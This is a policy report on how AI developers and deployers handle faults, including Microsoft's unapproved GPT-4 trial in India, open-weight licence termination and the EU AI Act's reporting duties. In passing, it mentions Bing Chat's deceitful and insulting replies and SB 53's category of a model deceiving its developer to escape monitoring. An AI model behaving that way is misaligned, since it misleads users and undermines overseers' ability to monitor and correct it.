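After the article came out, Shaw corrected himself, saying Microsoft had found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). A flight is a trial on some of a product's real users. Shaw added that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

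The denial may have been an honest mistake. According to Winaero, Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. A spokesman could easily have confused the two tests. Even so, a company with good records of which models it had tested on the public would have found the answer before the article appeared.

Shaw's second statement confirms that the test happened and that the board hadn't reviewed it. The claim that the board took no action afterwards still rests on Kokotajlo's account. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 caused the strange behaviour. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the chatbot already had problems during public testing in November 2022, and the test Shaw confirmed mixed in only some results from the new model.

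Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If the board learned of the test only from complaints, as Kokotajlo said, the people at OpenAI who gave that advice apparently didn't tell the board.

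Microsoft doesn't seem to have faced any penalty. It launched the new Bing in February 2023 and kept its access to OpenAI's models. The test had more effect inside OpenAI, because Altman hadn't told the directors about it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists this among the reasons they came to distrust him. They dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

### Why secure access wasn't enough

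The earlier reporting model predicts that a deployer with secure access will report faults. With *s* close to zero and the toy maker's original figures, a report would cost $0.1 million, while silence would cost at least $0.5 million, even if the developer could not punish silence.

But Microsoft's decision in India was whether to ask permission before a test, and asking permission takes time. Suppose a search company expects a safety review to delay a test by a month, at a cost of $2 million, and expects that skipping the review would add $0.5 million to the harm it pays for. Skipping the review would then save the company $1.5 million, so it has a financial reason to wait only if the expected penalty is greater than that. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the penalty itself has to exceed $3 million.

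So lasting access rights can make a deployer more willing to admit a fault but less willing to wait for approval. Neither company has said that the joint board could impose a penalty, and when the board later approved the Indian test, Microsoft's staff would have learned that they could seek approval after a test had begun.

The companies could agree in advance on penalties that don't threaten the whole licence. For example, an unapproved test would have to stop until the board had reviewed it, and the team responsible would not get the next early model for three months. The companies could also require a report to both companies' directors, which would have prevented Altman from keeping the test to himself.

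Microsoft hasn't explained why it skipped the review, and the Bing team may not have known that a small trial needed one. In that case, a technical check would work better than a penalty. For instance, Microsoft's systems could block real users' queries from reaching an unreleased model until someone recorded the board's approval.

### How much one episode shows

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical in June 2024, partly because the Indian test was the only specific complaint from Kokotajlo's group. The article also relied on Microsoft's denial, which Microsoft has since withdrawn, but its first reason for scepticism still has some force. The test was small, the board eventually approved it, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. The procedure was only about a year old, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board again.

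However, the public learned of this episode only because Kokotajlo, a former employee, described it. He had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares. Few people would do the same, so other bypassed reviews could easily have stayed secret. The case shows that a lasting partner skipped a joint review without visible penalty, but not how often this happens.

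Microsoft and OpenAI have also worked together successfully. Before the limited release of Bing Chat, OpenAI helped Microsoft look for faults in the underlying model by attacking it. Microsoft's experts then tested the product the same way over many rounds, and Microsoft used what they found in its filters and tests. This is Microsoft's own account, written for a government, but it describes the exchange of knowledge about the model and the product that is needed to diagnose a problem fully.

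The work didn't prevent a bad launch. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. In February 2023 the chatbot gave users insulting, deceitful and sulky replies. These tended to appear in long conversations, so Microsoft quickly limited conversations to five turns. Business Today (2023) reported that it then took several months of work before users could have long conversations again without such replies.

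Secure access helped Microsoft at this stage because, unlike a suspended toy maker, it could keep the chatbot running in a restricted form and test each change on the same model. Microsoft published the limit on conversation length, and the reason for it, in its 2023 paper. Two years later FoloToy's bear gave its worst answers in long conversations, so evidently not every company that built on OpenAI's models had learned from this.

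Joint repairs of this kind may become harder. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the company was developing competing models. OpenAI therefore has more reason to keep its training methods to itself, even when Microsoft's engineers need to know them to trace a fault.

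## Open-weight licences: termination without a switch

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run through 2032, but Microsoft may still need OpenAI to explain how it trained them. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model can keep its copy indefinitely and may never speak to the developer. If the developer terminates the licence, the deployer loses the legal right to use the model, but its copy still works.

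A developer that offers a model through an API can withdraw it from everyone at once. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, reportedly because a US directive limited access to US nationals (Solicitors Journal, *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts*, 2026). Four months later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, so nobody could withdraw that model in the same way. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers. A court could order the owner of those computers to stop using the model, but somebody would first have to find out that the owner had it.

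### What ends the right to use a model

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets Meta terminate the licence if a deployer breaches any term, and the deployer must then delete the model and stop using it. The clause has no cure period. The Llama 3.2 licence has the same clause.

Llama licences also end automatically if the deployer brings certain lawsuits. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, these are claims that the model or its output infringes "intellectual property or other rights" belonging to the deployer. If a toy maker sued Meta because Llama had copied the stories written for its talking bear, the toy maker would lose its licence on the day it filed, before any judge had considered the claim. A claim that a faulty model had injured a child probably wouldn't end the licence, because the injury doesn't infringe a right that the toy maker owns.

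Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, also allow termination for any breach without a cure period. The deployer must then delete the original model and its "Model Derivatives", which include versions it has retrained and separate models it trained on Gemma's answers to perform like Gemma. A toy maker that had spent a year adapting Gemma to its bear would have to delete the adapted model.

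Google also reserves the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. The April 2024 version already included this right. But the clause doesn't give Google a way to reach weights downloaded to someone else's computer. The clause could still matter if the copy runs on Google's own cloud, or if a website that distributes a modified version agrees to take it down.

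A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) attaches a list of forbidden uses to a published model, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the list too. BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote one for its language model BLOOM in 2022. It was soon adapted into the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. SIL International drew on that licence for its models of indigenous languages and added a limit on commercial use. AMD's *Micro-World* licence belongs to the same family and covers source code and data as well as the model.

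CreativeML Open RAIL-M has nearly the same remote-restriction clause as Gemma, but it also requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". A toy maker could probably meet this requirement by testing a new version before switching to it, and the developer would still be unable to install it for them.

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive software licences with no list of forbidden uses. Under Apache 2.0, a deployer that sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent loses its own patent licence for that model. MIT has no termination clause and mainly requires people to keep the copyright notice.

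| Licence | What can end the deployer's rights | Must it report failures to the developer? | Must it install updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Any breach; a lawsuit claiming infringement | No | No |
| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | Any breach | No | No |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | A patent lawsuit ends the patent licence; the developer may restrict forbidden uses | No | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
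| Apache 2.0 | A patent lawsuit ends the patent licence | No | No |
| MIT | No termination clause | No | No |

None of the five licences specifically requires a deployer to stop using a version because it has turned out to be unsafe. Llama 4's usage policy forbids deployers to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems (Meta). A toy maker that knew its bear gave children dangerous advice would therefore have to warn parents, but would not have to tell Meta. In its Llama policies, Meta asks people to report bugs and violations but does not require them to.

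Google can indirectly order companies to stop using a Gemma model for a particular purpose, because its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* reserves the right to change the list of forbidden uses. If Google learned that an older Gemma model was unsafe for small children, it could add toys to the list and terminate the licence of any toy maker that kept using the model in its products. A company that had downloaded the model before the change might dispute whether the new rule applied to it.

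### Developers drop their own conditions

Gemma 4, released in April 2026, was the first Gemma model that Google licensed under Apache 2.0. Google wanted people to build on the model "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", according to its *Gemma 4* (2026). A deployer that moves from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 no longer faces the use restrictions, the remote-restriction clause or the risk of termination for misuse. Google gave up little practical power over copies on private machines, but it did lose a contractual reason to ask a website to remove a dangerous version.

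Meta has been less consistent. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model designed to run on the user's own machine, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions but noted that Meta had published only the weights, not the training data or code (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Two months later Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new licence of its own, the Muse Model License.

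Under the new licence, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it offers the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, imposes no such requirement and releases its models under permissive licences such as MIT.

The threshold seems to be about money, but it could also help with safety. Meta will know which large companies serve its model and will have a signed contract with each. It could use those contracts to require, for instance, that a host replace a faulty version within a week or pass on customers' reports. Meta's announcement mentions no such terms.

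Because of these changes, a deployer has to check the licence of the exact version it uses. For example, according to IntuitionLabs, some Mistral models need a separate licence for any commercial supply, however small the company.

### Finding and proving a breach

A developer that wants to enforce an open-weight licence first has to find out about the breach. It has no logs of how the deployer uses the model, so it depends on a journalist, a competitor or an angry customer to expose the breach. It then has to show that the product runs on its model, which the deployer may have renamed and retrained. If the deployer ignores a letter, the developer has to sue, and even after winning it can't easily check that every copy has been deleted.

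The legal basis for termination may also be weak. Copyright protects human creative work, and weights come out of an automatic training process, so a court might decide that copyright doesn't cover them. The developer would then have to rely on the licence as a contract, which normally binds only people who accept it. Google tries to address this in the older Gemma terms by treating any use as acceptance, wherever the copy came from. The terms also require anyone who passes Gemma on to include the use restrictions in their agreement with the next user. If someone leaves the restrictions out, the next user can argue that they never agreed to them.

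The number of copies makes such gaps likely. Google says that by April 2026 people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Those totals don't show how many variants still carry Google's terms, but Google could hardly check them all by hand.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said that its policy didn't allow this, but it couldn't cut off access to weights the researchers already had. There seems to be no public case in which a court has made a deployer delete downloaded weights for breaking a use restriction. Deployers may mostly obey the restrictions, but developers would rarely find out if they didn't.

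A licence was never likely to deter an army. The terms probably have more influence on a toy company that has to satisfy shops and insurers, because its lawyers won't want it to sell a product it has no right to sell. But toy companies are also among the easiest deployers to persuade without threatening termination.

### One flaw after release

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model in the same way as Muse Spark Open, and a toy maker uses it in a toy bear. In long conversations, the model starts talking about sex, as GPT-4o did in the Kumma bear. Parents are the first to notice, and they complain to the toy maker. The developer learns of the flaw only if its own staff find it or someone tells them.

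The toy maker can immediately shorten the bear's memory, add a filter or retrain its copy of the model. It can also rerun the failed conversation on the same version of the model, because nobody else can change that version or cut off access to it. The toy maker can't inspect the developer's training data, though, so it may remove the symptom without learning the cause. It may also lack the staff to retrain a model.

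If the toy maker reports the flaw, the developer can train and publish a corrected version. How that version reaches each product depends on how the product gets the model. Meta's announcement lists seven companies that serve Muse Spark Open through their own APIs and four services that offer it for download. A hosting company can replace the old version for all its customers or let them choose between the two. A deployer that downloaded the model has to hear about the correction, download it and test it. If the deployer retrained its copy, it also has to repeat that work on the new version. Every published variant of the old model keeps the flaw until its maker does the same.

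In a hypothetical case, 1,000 products use a flawed model, 400 of them through hosts that switch to a fixed version within a week. If a third of the other 600 update within a year, 400 products still have the flaw after that year, and the developer doesn't know which ones.

Announcing the correction is also risky. An API developer can fix a flaw quietly and describe it afterwards. An open-weight developer has to publish the new version before anyone can install it, which may show attackers what is wrong with copies that people haven't updated. Attackers can also keep the old version on purpose, so a later fix is useful mainly against accidents like the bear's. Finding flaws before release is therefore more important. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be open, and that the model met its thresholds for release. But Meta also encourages developers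 to retrain the model, and as AI Dungeon's makers discovered, retraining on the wrong text can introduce unsafe behaviour.

### Less fear, and less to gain from reporting

In the earlier reporting model, suppose the toy maker downloads the weights. The developer then can't switch off the bear, so the toy maker runs almost no risk of losing access, whether or not it reports the problem. Its choice depends on the value of the developer's help. With the original figures, a quiet repair leaves $0.2 million of harm and a joint repair leaves $0.1 million, so the toy maker gains $0.1 million by reporting, less the cost of preparing the report. If it can cut the harm to $0.1 million by retraining its copy alone, it gains nothing by reporting.

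The developer also has less reason to help. It earns no usage fees from a downloaded copy, and Google, for example, excludes liability for all damages as far as the law allows. The developer may still want the report to protect its reputation and improve its next model. But these licences give a small toy maker no right to a reply, and it can't count on getting one.

Open weights make other kinds of cooperation easier. Under Apache 2.0, the toy maker can publish its repaired model for other toy makers to use. It can also name the original model that went wrong, unlike a customer bound by OpenAI's ban on publicity. Outside researchers can test a downloaded model as aggressively as they like without risking their accounts. These freedoms help when many products share a flaw, as long as somebody does the work and the others hear about it. If a company fixes its own toy and publishes nothing,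 everyone else still has the flaw, and no developer is watching across products to notice it.

A deployer can get some benefits of both routes by using a hosted model and keeping a downloaded copy in reserve. According to a reply in Dawid_M's forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, Google's API terms apply to people who use Gemma 4 through its API but not to people who download the model. A toy maker could run its bear on Google's API and switch to its own copy if Google suspended it. A suspension would then disrupt its business much less, so it could report faults more freely. It could also do what Jason Rohrer did with Project December, and move to its unmonitored copy as soon as the developer asked for a change it didn't like.

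## What the law requires of both sides

Neither OpenAI's standard agreement nor the main open-weight licences require a toy maker to tell the developer that its bear gives children dangerous advice. Some laws do impose such duties. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which covers the whole chain from the model to the finished product. It bans some uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit.

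Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet, so none of the disputes described so far tested the high-risk duties. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

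The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than the other sections of this report do. Suppose a software company builds a recruiting tool on a developer's model, and a retailer uses the tool to rank applicants. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" of a model and the software company is the "provider" of an AI system. Only the retailer is a "deployer", because the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers organisations that use an AI system under their own authority.

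A talking toy bear may not count as high-risk. AI in a toy is high-risk only if toy-safety law requires an outside body to assess the toy, and makers can sell many toys after assessing the toys themselves.

### What the developer must tell its customers

Whatever the product, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. This partly fills a gap in OpenAI's standard agreement, because a new version's known tendency to give children dangerous advice arguably belongs in the documentation. But the developer only has to make the documentation available, so a toy maker that doesn't check it may miss the change.

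A company that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the European Commission, which published a form for this purpose in July 2026. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises confidentiality but doesn't accept anonymous complaints.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, gives some protection from retaliation to employees who report a breach at another company they deal with through their work. It also protects their employer from indirect retaliation, such as a refusal to supply services. A developer that cut off a deployer because the deployer's engineer had reported it to the authorities could therefore be breaking the law. But the directive only protects reports of lawbreaking, so it would not help a toy maker that told its developer about a fault in its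 own bear if the fault broke no law.

### When the developer must help

Article 25 deals with companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even if the technology is the same.

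The original supplier must then "closely cooperate" with the new provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, lists what this includes where relevant: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. A company needs much the same things to diagnose a fault, but the Act requires them mainly so that the company can show that its system complies.

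Some companies may become providers of high-risk systems without noticing. Schnurr considers it unclear, for example, whether a retailer that gives all its staff a general assistant becomes such a provider when its personnel department uses the assistant to summarise CVs. A retailer that doesn't know it has this role won't ask for the help that comes with it.

The supplier owes no help under this rule if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A usage policy could do this in one sentence, for example by forbidding customers to use the system to rank job applicants. A software company that builds such a recruiting tool anyway takes on all the provider's duties and can't demand the supplier's documentation or test access. It has also broken the policy, so a contract like OpenAI's would let the supplier suspend its access.

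In the earlier reporting model, a ban on using the AI to rank applicants raises *s*, the chance of losing access after a report, close to one. A company can hardly ask the developer how the AI fails at ranking applicants without revealing that it uses it for that purpose. The ban may still reduce harm overall if it deters most companies from building such tools, but those that build them anyway have a strong reason to fix problems without the developer's help.

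Many policies are less absolute. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as employment without human review, which implies that a recruiting tool with human review is acceptable. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such a rule clearly excluded high-risk use. The Act also doesn't settle where a supplier must state a ban, or whether it must back the ban with technical measures.

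A supplier might forbid high-risk uses in its terms while its sales staff encourage them. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that such a ban shouldn't release a supplier from its obligations if it knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it. This would close the loophole, but regulators haven't adopted the recommendation.

### Agreements with suppliers

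Article 25(4) better fits a company that buys access to a bare model and builds its own recruiting tool around it, because that company isn't changing the purpose of an existing system. The provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a part to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give, so that the provider can fully comply with the Act.

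The 2026 amendment added AI models to the parts named in this paragraph of Article 25. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators had also wanted to make breaches punishable. Article 25 itself contains no penalty.

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. On a literal reading, a developer could refuse to help a company that repurposed its chat system, yet have to help one that built the same tool on its model. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to opt out of this duty too, because otherwise rules meant for risky products would spread to ordinary digital services. The concern is fair, but the argument also favours large suppliers, and Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that published the paper.

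The Act leaves the details to the agreement. A provider has to investigate serious incidents and correct its system, so it could argue that the agreement must keep a test account open during a suspension. OpenAI's standard agreement does not provide for this. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

A company that uses a model through a cloud service such as Bedrock may have a contract with the cloud provider but not with the developer. Schnurr prefers a system in which each company asks its direct supplier, which asks the next one. This is more practical than making a small company find and sign up every supplier in the chain, but an urgent question about a fault would take longer to reach the engineers who can answer it.

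The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some duties but not others. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the Article 53 documentation, unless the model is one of the most powerful, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". But the open-source exception to Article 25(4)'s requirement for a written agreement doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the developer may need an agreement with a company it has never heard of. The licence may be the only document between them, and it typically doesn't commit the developer to help.

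### Who must report an incident

For high-risk systems, the Act requires the retailer to report problems to the software company. If the retailer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the software company and the authorities and stop using the tool (European Commission, *Article 26*). It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the software company and then to the authorities.

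Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. PIRG's test conversations with the Kumma bear wouldn't have qualified, because they harmed nobody. The software company must in turn report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. If its tool presents a risk, it must also investigate the causes with the customer that reported the problem, under Article 20.

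No article specifically extends that joint investigation to the developer. Schnurr points out that Article 73, on serious incidents, requires providers to cooperate with authorities but creates no equivalent duty between companies in the supply chain. Suppliers have to help only as far as Article 25(4) and the agreement under it require. The software company also doesn't have to tell the developer what happened.

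Developers of models with systemic risk have their own duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

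The Code also requires signatories to give companies that build on their models a clear channel for reporting incidents, though those companies don't have to use it. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about regulators, but a developer could still treat the reported facts as a breach of its usage policy.

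### Reporting a flaw to the maker of a component

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation, according to the text in Cyberday's *Article 13.6*. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements and lists internet-connected talking toys among those needing stricter assessment.

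Whether a model counts as a component probably depends on where it runs. If the toy maker installs an open-weight model in the bear, the model is software inside the product, and the duty seems to apply. The same is probably true if the toy maker runs the model on its own servers, because the law treats remote processing that a manufacturer designs for its product as part of the product. The law doesn't specifically mention a model that the toy maker uses through a developer's API. That model looks more like an outside service, because the toy maker hasn't integrated the software and isn't responsible for its design.

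If that reading is right, the duty to tell the developer applies mostly where the developer can't switch the product off. An open-weight developer would receive reports that its own licence doesn't require, and the toy maker would risk little by sending them. The API customer has more reason to stay silent and would have no duty to report.

The duty also covers only vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. A flaw that let a stranger send the bear a message and make it repeat a family's conversations would count, but advice about matches in answer to a child's question wouldn't, because nobody is attacking the bear. Sorena's *Vulnerability handling and disclosure*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, adds that the flaw must be in the component itself, not only in how the manufacturer combined it with other code. Many faults in AI products arise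 from the model and the product's instructions together, so a toy maker might have to diagnose a fault before it knew whether it had to report it.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A customer's complaint can trigger these deadlines, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. However, the developer may not receive these reports.

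### European limits on cutting off a deployer

None of the AI Act's supply-chain articles stops a developer from suspending or terminating access. Two other European laws restrict how some digital suppliers end a service, but neither clearly covers a model API.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services leave on no more than two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027 the old provider can't charge for the move. When OpenAI gave Cursor notice, The Next Web pointed out that nobody had ruled on whether a model API is such a service. The definition covers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. A developer could argue that its API falls outside this definition because it sells answers from a model and the customer never controls the computers. Even if the rules apply to model APIs, they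 help only customers that choose to leave.

Article 13 of the Data Act, on unfair terms, is more relevant to termination. It presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the company that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice. A court would consider whether the customer could switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose. This fits the toy maker's problem well. But the article covers only terms about access to data and its use, or about liability and remedies for data-related obligations. A general right to end an API contract may fall outside it, although prompts and answers are data and the contract governs their use.

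The toy maker would also need to have tried and failed to negotiate the term, which a company that clicked "accept" probably hasn't done. The presumption covers termination but not suspension, and it doesn't apply if the supplier had serious grounds for ending the contract. A product that endangers children would often provide such grounds.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 is stricter. A platform that suspends a business must give it the reasons, including the specific facts behind the decision, by the time the suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before terminating the whole service, with exceptions such as repeated breaches. Anthropic's notice to Belo, which named no rule, employee or date, would have fallen well short of this standard.

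But the regulation covers services such as online marketplaces, which help businesses offer goods or services to consumers. The API a toy maker uses doesn't do this, since parents buy the bear in a shop and may never hear of the developer. The regulation fits better where a developer runs a store in which businesses sell to consumers through the developer's assistant. Businesses that offer customised GPTs inside ChatGPT might have a better claim than API customers to be given reasons, even though OpenAI's terms allow it to remove a GPT without notice. The claim would depend on whether the store helps consumers deal directly with those businesses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so a deployer shouldn't rely on it.

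Competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to keep supplying a customer, but a small deployer would have trouble proving its case before it ran out of money.

### California and New York

The two main US state laws on frontier AI impose their reporting duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

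The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model contributing to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include some thefts of a model's weights and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A biased recruiting tool or a toy bear that explains how to light matches would almost certainly not qualify.

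A company that only builds on a model has no reporting duty under SB 53. It can still use the state's reporting mechanism, which is open to the public. But the law's protection against retaliation covers employees of the developer who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't stop the developer from cutting off a customer that reports one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it doesn't require ordinary deployers to report. It has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower rules, although New York's general labour law protects employees who report some dangers. The two laws change almost nothing for a deployer deciding whether to tell its developer about a fault.

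### One faulty update under these rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a developer updates a model with systemic risk, and the update makes the recruiting tool rank older applicants lower. The developer allows such tools, and the software company uses the model through the developer's API. On 10 April the retailer's staff notice the pattern. If the pattern amounts to age discrimination, it is a serious incident under the AI Act.

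| Step | What EU law requires | What depends on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer reports the problem | It must tell the software company and the authorities immediately | Little |
| The software company reports the incident | It must normally tell the authorities by 25 April | Little |
| The software company tells the developer | Nothing specific | Whether it must report, and whether the developer may suspend it for doing so |
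| The developer helps with the diagnosis | A written agreement must cover the help needed for compliance | What the developer hands over, and how quickly |
| The developer reports to the AI Office | It must report a serious incident that involves its model | How much the software company must contribute |
| The developer corrects the model and warns other customers | It must keep its documentation up to date | Whether it sends a warning, and by when it fixes the fault |
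| The developer restores access after a suspension | Nothing specific | The evidence it accepts and the time it takes |

Some of the evidence may already be gone. The Act requires the retailer and the software company to keep the logs they control, but Schnurr notes that a company using an API typically can't access the supplier's logs. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, those from the first ten days of March will be gone by 10 April. The software company needs its own copies of the requests and answers to show when the rankings changed.

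The Act also forbids the software company to alter its tool during the investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. That rule doesn't bind the developer, which could replace the model again the next day. The software company then couldn't reproduce the fault, even if it had kept every log. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the developer to keep the old version available for testing and, if it suspends the tool, to leave the software company's test account open.

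## Control and safety duties in phone, drug and aircraft partnerships

European law leaves the contract to settle much of how an AI developer and a deployer fix a fault together, including whether the deployer must report the fault and how soon the developer must fix it. Phone makers, drug companies and airlines also depend on products designed by other companies, and their contracts and regulators settled many of these questions years ago.

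### Phones: deadlines for installing a fix

Google develops Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, and other companies build phones around it. When somebody finds a security hole in Android, Google writes a fix, but each phone maker has to adapt the fix to its own devices and send it to their owners. Many makers were slow to do this, especially for older or less popular models.

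In 2018 The Verge obtained a confidential contract in which Google set deadlines for device makers' security updates. It covered phones and tablets launched after 31 January 2018 that more than 100,000 people had activated. Makers had to issue security updates for at least two years, with at least four in the first year. By the end of each month, they also had to fix every flaw that Google had identified more than 90 days earlier, which gave them roughly three to four months per flaw, depending on the date Google identified it. The rule applied to 75% of each maker's covered models from July 2018 and to all of them from January 2019.

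If a maker fell behind, Google could withhold approval of its future phones. Google had this power because makers wanted its apps, including the Play Store. Anyone can build a phone on Android's open-source code without those apps, but few customers outside China would buy it.

This sanction leaves existing phones working. A maker that misses a deadline may lose next year's sales, but it can still send the late fix to people who already own its phones. A suspended API customer loses the model it needs to test a repair. A phone maker can also tell from the deadlines whether it is in breach, whereas a toy maker can't easily predict whether OpenAI will see a "credible risk of harm" in something its toy bear said.

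An AI developer could copy Google by refusing to approve a deployer's next product until the deployer had repaired the last one. But developers would first have to start requiring approval for products, and they currently ask new customers for very little. Withholding the next model, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor, is a poor substitute because that model may contain the fix.

Google's approach might suit open-weight developers better. They can't switch off a downloaded copy, but they could reserve other benefits, such as use of their brand name or early access to new versions, for deployers that install safety corrections on time.

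It isn't clear how well the contract worked. Google told The Verge that most devices in use, across more than 200 models from over 30 makers, had a security update from the last 90 days. But Google had also redesigned Android to make updates easier, so the contract may not be the reason. TechTarget's *Google sets Android security updates rules but enforcement is unclear* questioned whether Google would enforce any penalties, and there seems to be no public case of Google refusing a phone for breaking the update rules. Android Authority noted that the leaked contract officially covered only the European Economic Area, though it thought Google's global rules were probably similar or stricter.

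Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) reported that Google has since switched to "risk-based" updates, sending out fixes for the most dangerous flaws each month and keeping most of the others for quarterly releases. Google's current contracts with phone makers are confidential, so the 90-day rule may have changed too.

Public law now regulates some of the same matters. Under EU ecodesign rules that have applied since June 2025, phone makers that issue security updates must keep them available for at least five years after they stop supplying a phone model, and must normally pass on a new fix within four months. The UK requires makers to state how long they will provide security updates, but doesn't set a minimum period.

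### Arm's notice to Qualcomm

Phone makers' suppliers also depend on licences. Arm owns the instruction set (the basic commands) that nearly all phone processors use. Qualcomm has a licence to design its own processors that use it. In October 2024 Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel that licence.

The dispute began with Qualcomm's purchase of Nuvia, a chip start-up with its own Arm licence. Arm argued that Qualcomm needed its permission to use Nuvia's work, and Qualcomm argued that its existing licence covered it. The case went to trial in December 2024. According to TechPowerUp's *Qualcomm CEO Confirms Arm's Withdrawal of License Breach Notice* (2025), the jury found that Qualcomm's laptop processors did not violate its licence, but it could not agree on every question, and Arm asked for a new trial.

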